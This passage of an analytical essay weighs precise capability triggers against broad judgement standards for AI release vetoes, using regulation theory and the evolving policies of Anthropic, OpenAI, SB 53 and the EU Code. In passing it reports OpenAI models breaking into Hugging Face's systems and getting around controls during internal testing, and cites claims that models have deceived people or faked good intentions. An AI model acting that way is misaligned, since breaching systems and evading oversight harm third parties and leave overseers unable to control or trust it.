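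Diver also finds that instructions to an agency's own staff can safely be vaguer than rules for the public, because the staff have similar training and their superiors watch them closely. This finding does not carry over to a safety committee, even though the committee is also internal.

 

At an AI company, the committee's supervisors may include executives who want the launch to go ahead. Close supervision then gives the committee a reason to be lenient, so exact wording in its veto powers matters more.

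### When the company moves first

Kaplow assumes that everyone knows what it costs to comply. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, keep the same order of events but drop that assumption. In their example, a regulator must decide how much capital banks should hold to absorb losses. More capital makes the banking system safer, but only the banks know how much it costs them.

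In an example of the model, again with invented numbers, high capital has a safety benefit worth 10 and costs a low-cost bank 4 and a high-cost bank 14. The regulator would therefore like only the low-cost bank to hold it. With a rule, the regulator has to decide before seeing anything. If p is the probability that the bank has low costs, requiring high capital is worthwhile when 10 > 4p + 14(1 − p), or when p is above 40%.

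With a standard such as "take due care", the regulator waits to see what the banks do and then decides what due care requires. If there are many small banks, the regulator can learn something about their costs from their choices, and no single bank can do much to distort what the regulator learns. Some banks will guess wrong and have to pay for corrections, but the regulator often ends up with a better requirement than it could have written at the start.

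One large bank can exploit the same arrangement. Suppose that raising capital late costs an extra 8 and the regulator is 90% sure that the bank has low costs. A rule requiring high capital would have an expected net benefit of 10 − (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14) = 5. Under a standard, the bank starts with low capital because it knows that the regulator won't make it raise more later. Raising capital late would cost even a low-cost bank 4 + 8 = 12, for a benefit of 10, so a regulator who cares about total welfare wouldn't require it.

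A release committee faces one large developer, which is the bad case. Safeguards that cost little to build in during training can be very expensive to add in the week before launch, when customers are waiting. A committee that honestly weighs the costs and benefits as they stand on the day it meets may therefore clear a model that it would have stopped a year earlier. Management can get this result without bullying the committee if it waits to ask until development is far enough along.

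Kotowski and colleagues conclude that rules are immune to this sort of manoeuvre, but they assume that the regulator will enforce an announced rule even when enforcement has become wasteful. They suggest that a regulator may lose something by backing down. A company that can amend its own threshold shortly before a launch might lose very little by doing so, in which case it regains the first move.

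Their model doesn't always favour rules, either. Standards do better when the regulator is very unsure what the right policy is, and few regulators have been as unsure as people judging a new kind of AI model. Standards also tend to do better when late corrections are easy to make. This suggests different wordings for different safeguards. A committee can wait to decide on a filter that engineers can switch on in an afternoon. For protections that the company must build in during training, or before it publishes the weights, the committee would do better to state its demands early.

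### Who notices when nobody enforces

Enforcement is perfect in the bank model, but in practice it takes money, time and goodwill. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) examines what people learn when the authorities don't act against someone's conduct. If a driver passes a police car at 80 in a 65 zone and isn't stopped, other drivers learn that the police aren't enforcing the limit. If the law only requires reasonable driving, they can't tell whether the police were lax or thought the driving was reasonable.

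Almendares and Gilbert conclude from this that a weak authority can be better off with vague laws. Standards usually cost more to enforce, which by itself would suggest lower compliance. But they also make it harder to see how little enforcement there is, and people who are unsure may comply just in case.

The mechanism applies easily to a release veto. If the rule requires a veto above 60% and the company launches a model that scored 65%, everyone who knows the score knows that the committee failed to act. Under a judgement clause, the same launch might mean that the committee was weak, or that it looked carefully and found the risk acceptable.

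It is less clear whether the result carries over. Keeping people guessing works on people who don't know the committee, but the teams that build models deal with it at every launch. After three or four easy approvals, they will have a good idea of how much resistance to expect, whatever the clause says. The board, the press and the state attorneys general see much less, but they are the ones who might act if the committee never objects. A clause whose breach is easy to detect helps them, provided that someone outside the company learns the relevant facts.

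### From legislatures to labs

In Kaplow's model, one body writes the law, another applies it, and a third has to obey it. Under a company's safety policy, the same company writes the rules, has to obey them, and can amend them. It also holds nearly all the evidence about whether it has complied.

This changes several terms of the break-even calculation. Kaplow assumes a legislature that minimises costs to society. A company bears the whole cost of a delayed launch, but if one of its models helps someone attack a hospital, much of the cost falls on other people. If it counted only its own costs, the company would give too little weight to wrong clearances and too much to wrong blocks. Diver names this gap between private and social preferences, along with poor information, as among the most likely causes of badly drafted regulations.

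A release veto also guides only a handful of teams in one company, whereas a speed limit saves millions of drivers from having to work out what speed is reasonable. The savings on legal advice, a large part of the case for rules in the original model, therefore mostly disappear. A precise rule would still let those teams plan ahead, and that benefit could be large if it leads them to build safeguards early.

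The lifetime of the rule also matters. In the worked example, the threshold expired after four releases because the technology had moved on. If the company controls amendments, it may replace the threshold at the fifth release because that is the first release the threshold would have blocked. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these two cases apart, since any company that raises its limit can say that the old test was out of date, and sometimes this will be true. If a threshold is replaced the first time it would block a release, the 360 hours spent on it have prevented nothing.

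### Formal and real authority

The company's control over the evidence is a problem whether the veto is defined by a rule or a standard. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A board with the right to reject any proposal from management may still approve them all because it doesn't know enough to do otherwise.

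In their model, a principal, such as a board, has the final say over which project to carry out, and an agent, such as management, looks for projects. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent succeeds, she accepts his recommendation, because choosing without information could be much worse and their interests partly overlap. If both fail, no project is carried out.

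Suppose the principal's charter gives her authority over every decision, but she becomes informed 20% of the time, while the agent becomes informed 90% of the time. She then makes her own choice in only 20% of cases. In another 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, she is uninformed and approves whatever the informed agent proposes. In the last 8%, neither is informed and there is no project.

Aghion and Tirole find that the agent's real authority grows when the principal is overloaded, when decisions are urgent, and when several superiors share the right to intervene and must all agree. They mention company directors who get involved only once the documents arrive and by then have little choice but to approve the annual report. A safety committee of part-time directors with a long technical file and a launch date next week is in much the same position, and a stronger veto wouldn't make it better informed.

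In the model, the agent's preferred project always has some value for the principal, so it makes sense for the principal to approve it without understanding it. A safety committee's position is different in an important way, because a launch that management favors could be disastrous from the committee's point of view. An uninformed committee might therefore do better to refuse, which is what placing the burden of proof on the company requires. If management can't get a launch approved until the committee understands the risks, it has a reason to explain them.

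A precise trigger can also help by reducing what the committee has to find out. Checking whether a score is above 60% takes far less expertise than judging whether a model is safe. But this gives the committee real authority only over the score. If management chooses the tasks, runs the test and reports the result, it still has most of the control but exercises it at an earlier stage.

Aghion and Tirole also give a reason to be careful with strong vetoes. An agent whose interests are far enough from the principal's may tell her less if she has formal authority, because he fears how she will use the information. When their interests are close, her authority can make him tell her more. A research team that mostly shares the committee's worries might bring it every troubling result, while a team that expects the committee to veto its project has an incentive to run fewer tests or write them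 up less clearly.

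## The case for precisely defined triggers

Advocates of exact triggers worry more about decisions made in the week before a launch than about the cost of reviews. By then the company has a finished model, waiting customers and many incentives to judge the risk acceptable. Advocates want the company to decide what counts as too dangerous a year or two earlier, before anyone knows which model that decision will delay.

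The best-known version of this idea is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models. He explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises that if a model has capability X, it will delay the model's release, or even its development, until protections Y are in place.

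### From a capability to a test

Karnofsky's main example concerns a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. If a model could advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance (Karnofsky suggests more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice. The developer may also store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't do both shouldn't keep the model.

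Karnofsky calls the dangerous capability a tripwire. Nobody can test for this one directly, because that would involve releasing weapons, so developers need substitutes. They could ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work on a harmless pathogen. They could also have a human expert play the model in a chat, to learn which steps a novice needs help with. The cheapest and most common method is to quiz the model on chemistry and biology.

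The quiz is meant to be easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on it is probably far from the tripwire, while one that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer that makes the protections compulsory when test results indicate that the tripwire is near.

On this account, a good precise trigger combines a fixed description of the danger with an easy-to-run test for when to start acting as if the model poses that danger. The threshold wording in the sample clauses includes only the test. "60% of a named set of hacking tasks" doesn't describe what the tasks are supposed to detect, so nobody can tell from the clause when they have stopped detecting it.

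### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its RSP, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. At ASL-3, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them, and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. It also needed strong protections against misuse, including a maximum time for responding to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would pause.

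The 2023 policy defined the protections more exactly than the trigger. A model needed ASL-3 protections if it could "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", which Karnofsky considers less specific than the tripwire in the example. Later versions were more exact. In the May 2025 version, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the test was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. That version also allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve quicker interim measures if those measures gave the same level of assurance.

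Other companies followed. METR compared twelve published policies and found that nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had both. The conditions it counted vary widely in strength, so these figures may overstate how widely companies have adopted the if-then form. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, wrote that it must restrict a model's deployment if it can't achieve the matching level of protection. Google DeepMind gave only examples of when it would find the risk acceptable. Microsoft said it preferred qualitative thresholds because they were more flexible.

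### Four reasons to fix the trigger early

#### Deciding in calm

People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on an if-then commitment. Those who expect the danger soon also expect the protections soon, while sceptics expect to pay for some tests and little else. Karnofsky presents this as an advantage of such commitments, but it only holds if they are made in advance, because once a particular model has met the trigger condition, one side has to give something up.

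Without a written trigger, people may also get used to things that would once have alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists promises somebody might have made in 2020, such as pausing if an AI system appeared to deceive people or fake good intentions. According to the post, models have since done or nearly done everything on the list, so companies should pause now.

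The example is good, but it supports two conclusions. The industry may have become complacent, or a trigger written in 2020 might have been a bad one that stopped all development because of some odd behaviour in a laboratory test. A change in what alarms people is not enough to show which is true.

A promise made before the pressure of a launch also has to stay in force until the launch. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP, four of them dated between February and May 2026. The count alone doesn't show that Anthropic has weakened its commitments, since a revision can just as easily tighten a policy. But at that pace, the policy may well change between when a model starts training and when the company wants to release it.

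#### Pointing to the text

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), treats rules as a way to allocate power. A rule prevents the person applying it from weighing certain considerations and leaves that weighing to whoever wrote the rule.

A precise trigger can protect a nervous reviewer. Suppose a model completes 63% of the hacking tasks. If the veto clause sets a threshold of 60%, the reviewer only has to point out that the model exceeded it. An executive who wants the launch must challenge the test or get the clause amended, and either will attract attention. If the clause instead relies on the reviewer's judgement, she has to argue that the risk is unacceptable against people who know the model better and may have a say in her next promotion, and she could lose even if she is right.

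But if the model scores 57% and the reviewer has found something else that worries her, the executive can point to the text. By Schauer's reasoning, whoever sets the threshold holds the power, and at most AI companies that is management. The argument for precise triggers is therefore much stronger where an outsider or an independent board has to approve the threshold.

Outsiders can also help judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Karnofsky describes red teaming, in which a dedicated team, possibly from outside the company, tries to make the model behave dangerously. The team certifies the safeguards only if its attempts fail. A reviewer can then cite those failed attempts, which are harder to dismiss than her own opinion.

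#### Planning for the test

A company that expects its models to reach a tripwire in two years can plan what to build and whom to hire before then. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several teams, including security, "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time. This is Anthropic's own account, and a fast-growing company might have hired those people anyway, but it suggests that the written standard affected budgets.

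The "then" half of the commitment helps most with planning. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework described dangerous capability levels but left the company to choose the protections case by case. An engineer who read it would have known which test results were cause for concern, but not which protections to build. If safeguards are expensive to add late, as in the bank model of Kotowski and colleagues, a committee that states only its trigger may still receive a finished AI model that lacks them.

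#### Seeing a breach

As Almendares and Gilbert's speeding example suggests, outsiders who know a model's test score can tell when a company has broken an exact limit. Whether this matters depends on the consequences. Until recently the consequence was bad publicity, but some promises now have legal force.

### When breaking the promise breaks the law

California's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's protections, its use of outside assessors and its capability thresholds, which the company sets rather than the state.

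A company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case, and precise wording makes that much easier. With a 60% limit, the attorney general could compare the framework with the summary of risk assessments and results that the company must publish alongside each new frontier model. If the company had promised only to avoid "unacceptable" risk, the attorney general would have to show that the company's judgement broke that promise, probably against extensive documented reasons for the launch.

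The law leaves a company several ways out. It can amend its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It sends its assessments of internal use to a state office that keeps them confidential, so outsiders would probably learn of a breach there only if someone reported it. (The law protects employees who work on these risks and report violations.)

Earlier drafts of the law were tougher. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A version before the State Assembly would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law doesn't require them.

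The European Union has gone further in regulating the wording itself. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives developers an easier way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

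The safety chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a signatory to define measurable tiers for each of the main risks, based on what a model can do. The model must not yet have reached at least one of these tiers. The signatory must also leave a safety margin, for instance because its tests may have missed some of what the model can do. It may proceed only if the risks are acceptable by these criteria. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary.

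According to Georgetown University's research centre CSET (2025), such tiers are valuable mainly because they are set in advance, so companies can't adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release. But companies still choose that tolerance themselves. A company could therefore meet the Code's requirement for a measurable tier by setting a limit that hardly any model would reach, although it would have to justify that limit to the EU's AI Office.

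The Code also divides responsibility for risk into four jobs, and offers a model arrangement that regulators will presume to be adequate:

- A board committee, or another independent body, oversees the process.
- Executives such as the head of research or product manage the risks that their own work creates.
- At least one other executive, who must not run research or product development, supports and monitors that work, including the risk assessments.
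- An internal auditor or someone similar checks for the board that the process is adequate.

This arrangement should make it harder for someone who wants a launch to also evaluate the model. But it doesn't give any of the four the right to stop a release, so the Code defines when a company must stop much more precisely than who can make it stop. The AI Office gets the full frameworks and model reports, but the public may not see a breach. CSET notes that companies have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only under limited conditions.

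### Will companies promise less?

A company's lawyers will prefer vague promises if only exact ones can lead to penalties. This is probably the most serious objection to the fourth argument, and small penalties may strengthen it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a launch by a month costs a company $50 million. A $1 million penalty for breaking a promise to delay won't make it wait. But changing "will" to "may" in next year's framework takes a few hours of a lawyer's time, so even a small risk of a $1 million penalty makes the change worthwhile. The penalty therefore leads the company to weaken its next promise without making it keep the current one. A larger penalty would do more to enforce existing promises, but it would also give the company more reason to weaken future ones.

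Companies can loosen their wording without a legal threat, though. In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that Karnofsky described in 2024, the company could release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. Under the April 2025 version, the test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The two tests may have worked similarly in practice, since somebody had to judge the score after safeguards, but the older one reads much more like a rule. OpenAI made the change before California enacted SB 53 and before the EU published its Code.

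A company could also keep its exact triggers in a private committee charter and publish a vaguer version. This would preserve the first three advantages, since the committee could still decide early, point to its charter and tell staff what to expect, but outsiders would no longer be able to spot a breach.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, offers a partial test of the objection. OpenAI designated it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code. The older Preparedness Framework also remains in force.

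| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards, if it thinks a release warrants this | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
| Internal use | Covers agents that only staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier | Covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight |
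| Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Decides whether a model has reached a danger level and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation | Makes recommendations that inform the written case for a release, "as available and appropriate" |
| Critical capabilities | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit halt |

Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "narrower, weaker version" of the old one. The campaign argues that the omissions cast serious doubt on whether OpenAI is committed to the stricter practices, because SB 53 penalties apply to breaches of the new framework.

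The criticism is strongest on internal use. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI limited its new framework's coverage of internal use to that example. Less than two months later, it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. The models did get around controls, so the framework might have applied, but its phrase "in some cases" leaves OpenAI plenty of room to say that it didn't.

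The gap on outside testing is smaller than the campaign suggests. "May" is weaker than "will", but the older promise already depended on OpenAI deciding that a release warranted outside tests. The SAG has lost more, because the new framework doesn't give it the job of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The group can propose changes to the text, as can several executives, but the legal department runs the process and decides which updates are required.

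"Narrower" is wrong about the harms, however. OpenAI counts a risk as severe in the new framework if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Both figures are far below those in the older framework, which starts at thousands of victims. The new one also adds harmful manipulation, although it sets no tiers for it, and covers loss of control more broadly. And if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI can't deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced it sufficiently. Under the older framework, management may simply accept the remaining risk. (OpenAI still decides what is acceptable.)

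Most of these stricter parts follow the law closely. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from SB 53, and the four risk categories come from the EU Code. Where SB 53 only required OpenAI to describe its approach, as with outside assessors, OpenAI wrote "may". One company's document can't establish a general pattern, and internal use doesn't fit the pattern well, but the document suggests that enforceable promises are about as precise as the law requires.

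OpenAI (2026) gave a less suspicious explanation in its announcement. It wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law, and that the new document addresses specific regulatory obligations. Writing a separate document for regulators is normal. METR (2025) published a template for one, based mainly on the EU Code, and warned that it didn't represent what METR would recommend without regulation.

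Even by its own account, though, OpenAI has put its stricter promises in a document that it doesn't present as its SB 53 framework, which is roughly what we would expect if the liability objection is right. The timing also fits, since OpenAI published the new framework about three months after a watchdog accused it of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, an accusation OpenAI disputes. But the law had only recently come into force, so OpenAI had reason to write a compliance document anyway.

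The separation may not protect OpenAI completely. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition too. OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices. The law also penalises materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If OpenAI told the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, the attorney general could sue over that statement, whichever document OpenAI calls its framework.

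## The case for a broad power to judge

An exact trigger works well only if its author can tell, a year or two ahead, which capabilities will be dangerous and how to test for them. Supporters of a broad power doubt that anyone can do this for AI. They would give the safety body something like the judgement wording, so that it can base its decision on the model it is reviewing rather than on an old forecast.

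### Why a principle can be clearer than a rule

In *Problems with Rules* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes several weaknesses of rules. Rule writers can't foresee every case, and circumstances change after they finish. Exact wording also shows people how to do the same harm without breaking the rule. Officials tend to use discretion anyway, often by quietly declining to enforce a rule when the result would be absurd. Sunstein thinks rules are often worth having despite these problems, so his argument supports choosing between rules and discretion by context.

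John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, goes further in *Rules and Principles* (2002), arguing that principles can give more certainty than rules when the subject is complex and changing and large economic interests depend on it. Well-paid advisers find gaps in a long rulebook, regulators patch them, and eventually nobody can say with confidence what the rules require. Braithwaite thinks the common assumption that rules give certainty and principles give flexibility is true of simple, stable conduct with little money at stake.

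Braithwaite's best-known evidence comes from nursing homes. American inspectors had more than 500 federal requirements to check, while Australian inspectors had 31 broad standards, yet the Australians agreed with one another more about which homes complied. An inspector can't check 500 items properly in one visit, so the American inspectors concentrated on different ones.

AI development is complex, changing and extremely lucrative, so it fits Braithwaite's conditions. But the nursing-home result may not transfer. Inspectors saw many similar homes and could compare their judgments, which gave broad phrases a shared meaning. A release committee may see six launches a year, each of a model unlike the last, so "unacceptable risk" may never acquire a settled meaning.

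Braithwaite expects a binding principle combined with detailed rules that serve only as guidance to do better still. OpenAI uses a similar method to decide whether a model has reached a danger level. Test scores are only indicative, and the finding depends on "holistic judgment". A model that fails the hacking tasks for a trivial reason, such as a badly configured tool, therefore needn't be judged below the danger level.

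The same reasoning supports a broad scope. Zico Kolter has described the Safety and Security Committee's remit as the "entire swath" of safety and security issues, which includes harm to users' mental health. A committee confined to the three categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could not act on that harm, however strong its veto. But Kolter's description covers only which issues the committee may consider, not how serious a problem must be to justify stopping a launch.

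### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about government regulation in *From Principles to Rules*. They ask how specific each requirement should be at most, and who should specify it. A regulator who doesn't know which behaviour would best serve the goal shouldn't prescribe one, even though a prescription would be easier to enforce. Who specifies the requirement matters because somebody still has to work out what a principle means in practice.

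After applying these questions to nine safety practices, they recommend that governments start with high-level principles and a few specific rules where they already know enough, then rely more on rules over time. They list seven assumptions behind this advice and accept that heavier use of rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong.

Several of the assumptions fit a release committee well. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and many safety practices are new. Developers are best placed to invent better ones and can cope with some uncertainty about what regulators want. Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at setting detailed rules. This seems even more plausible for part-time directors, who might spot a flaw in a safety argument but couldn't design a good hacking test.

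The other two assumptions are that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators lack expertise and information. To address these problems, Schuett and colleagues pair their principles with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and they want governments to build up regulatory capacity urgently. A company that adopts broad principles without comparable oversight is following only the easy part of their advice.

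### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic moved the opposite way, from rules to principles. In its original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. In a later version, it publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

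In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how an exception in a footnote grew broader. The 2023 version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

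The second version, from October 2024, also replaced fixed tests with a duty to make a case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The change moved the policy from a rule towards a standard, but Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

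#### The new text

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, but it moved the more demanding safeguards for future models into the industry recommendations and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

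Anthropic also stopped listing the controls that future models would need, a practice it now considered "overly rigid". It asks instead for a "strong argument" that, for instance, using the model or stealing its weights will not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay in a close race against careless competitors, which is the situation that worried Anthropic most.

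#### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. The first was that the thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, which was inconclusive too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

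Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Finally, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

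Anthropic added in the policy itself that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet.

Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues more broadly against rigid wording, writing that "binding commitments are harder to get right than I'd thought". A good commitment helps prevent wrong decisions later, but a bad one makes it harder to do the right thing and may lead staff to satisfy the letter of a requirement they consider unreasonable while ignoring its purpose.

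Karnofsky gives examples from inside Anthropic. The ASL-3 security standard led staff to concentrate on protecting model weights, perhaps while neglecting many duller improvements, and people disagreed about whether it covered theft by sophisticated employees. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready for the next level in time without something like a pause, potentially for years. Preparation lost its urgency, and the risk assessments came under "distortive pressure". Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold when doing so would be so costly.

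This is a serious problem for exact triggers, because the people who would suffer from a finding often help to make it. But Karnofsky also reports that Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he believes it wouldn't have managed this without something very like the old policy. Together, the examples suggest that specific commitments work when the target is near and achievable, and go wrong when it is several model generations away.

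#### The critics

Replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong were often angry. One commenter recalled more than a dozen times that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, and argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but thought that removing the if-then structure broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky answered that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and asked who exactly had promised what.

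In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund were more sympathetic; they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would use it as an excuse.

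#### A looser wording and a weaker promise

The February change replaced a rule with a standard and also weakened the commitment. Anthropic could have made only the first change by promising not to release any future model without a strong argument that it was safe. It wrote something close to that, but as a recommendation to the industry.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Effect |
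|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for future models | Named safety levels, with the higher ones mostly undefined | A "strong argument" about risk | Looser wording |
| Safeguards not ready | No training or deployment, unless a competitor triggers the exception | Delay promised in two situations | Weaker promise |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required, subject to the exception | Required whatever competitors do | Slightly stronger promise |
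| Approval | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case relies heavily on risks from competitors | Stronger check |

The weakening is smaller than it looks, because an exception in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to a competitor. But Anthropic used to need a reason to relax, and now it has to wait only if it has strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. When the evidence is unclear, it can now go ahead, whereas the old policy favoured waiting.

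#### Later versions and a delay

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. According to its policy page, version 3.1 clarified that the company was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). In the July text, version 3.4, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy doesn't require it. The company also rewrote its threshold for automated AI research in that version, saying the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Even under a policy based on judgement, the company had to keep revising the precisely defined parts.

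According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model probably hadn't met it. On 30 November, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the weights and improve alignment, and that Amodei called the delay proactive. Anthropic may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

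Supporters of flexible wording can fairly point out that Anthropic paused under a policy that critics had called empty. The company may also have been more willing to announce that it had met the threshold because doing so no longer implied a pause of several years. But securities filings are also under legal pressure to be candid, so the policy may deserve little credit for the disclosure. Critics can answer that the old policy would probably have required Anthropic either to stop for much longer or to invoke the exception openly.

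Management made this decision, so the delay is evidence that a company can restrain itself under a loose policy, but little evidence of whether a safety body could restrain the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI can be built safely, and his remaining promise is very open-ended: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

### What a reviewer can stand on

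The main objection to a broad power is that the safety body cannot support its decision with a score when management disagrees. Under the judgement wording, a reviewer has only her opinion, and an executive can usually find an expert with a different one.

Supporters reply that independence and access to information protect a reviewer better than precise wording does. Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause, one of the best-known commitments in the industry, within two and a half years. A reviewer who depends on management for her job and her test results can lose the argument even if her veto is exactly defined. She is much harder to overrule quietly if her position is secure and she sees the raw results.

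Anthropic has since moved some way towards this. Since April 2026 it has had to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly on training, tests and safeguards. The trust can also demand an external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. At least 200 employees see the unredacted reports.

But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision in most cases, so the trust could learn that a model was dangerous and have no direct power to stop it. Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability level, which would add some of the missing power.

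The supporters' reply works well against anyone who would rely on an exact trigger alone, but it is weaker against someone who wants both a trigger and an independent, well-informed committee, since such a committee could still use a number to cite. Karnofsky's examples suggest a drawback to setting a number, because staff may work towards it or avoid admitting that a model has reached it.

A committee can also have grounds for a veto without a numerical threshold if the company bears the burden of proof. If a release has to wait until the committee accepts a strong argument that the model is safe enough, a reviewer doesn't have to prove that the risk is unacceptable. She can name the step in the company's argument that she doesn't believe, and the launch waits until someone gives her a better one.

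## The case for exact procedures with open grounds

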